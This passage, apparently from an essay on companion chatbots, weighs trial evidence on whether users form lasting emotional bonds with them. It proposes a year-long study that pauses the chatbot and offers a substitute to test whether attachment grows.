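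The theory of knowing participation is consistent with most of these results. A reader may enjoy the last volume of a long series less than the first and still be sorry to finish it. She may also feel better after each chapter without her life improving. But the results are only weak evidence for the theory, because it would have fit equally well if enjoyment had grown, as it does with some series.

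The argument that people form lasting bonds with chatbots depends on some effect that builds up over time, and the trials found only hints of one: sadness in the final week, more goodbyes after a month, and growing reliance among people who discussed their personal lives. For most people, a month of short weekday conversations did not produce anything like the grief of the Replika users. That doesn't refute the theory, because a few dozen deeply attached people would barely change an average over nearly 2,000.

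A better trial would follow new companion users from their first conversation for at least a year and pause the chatbot without warning in the second week and again in the tenth month. Participants would agree to such pauses beforehand and know that the chatbot would return, so the end of the study could not explain any sadness they felt. During each pause, they could talk to an unfamiliar chatbot that was just as warm. If this substitute satisfied them as well in the tenth month as in the second week, their feelings would have lasted without becoming a bond. If they were less willing to accept it by the tenth month, and missed their own chatbot most on bad days, the bond would have grown.
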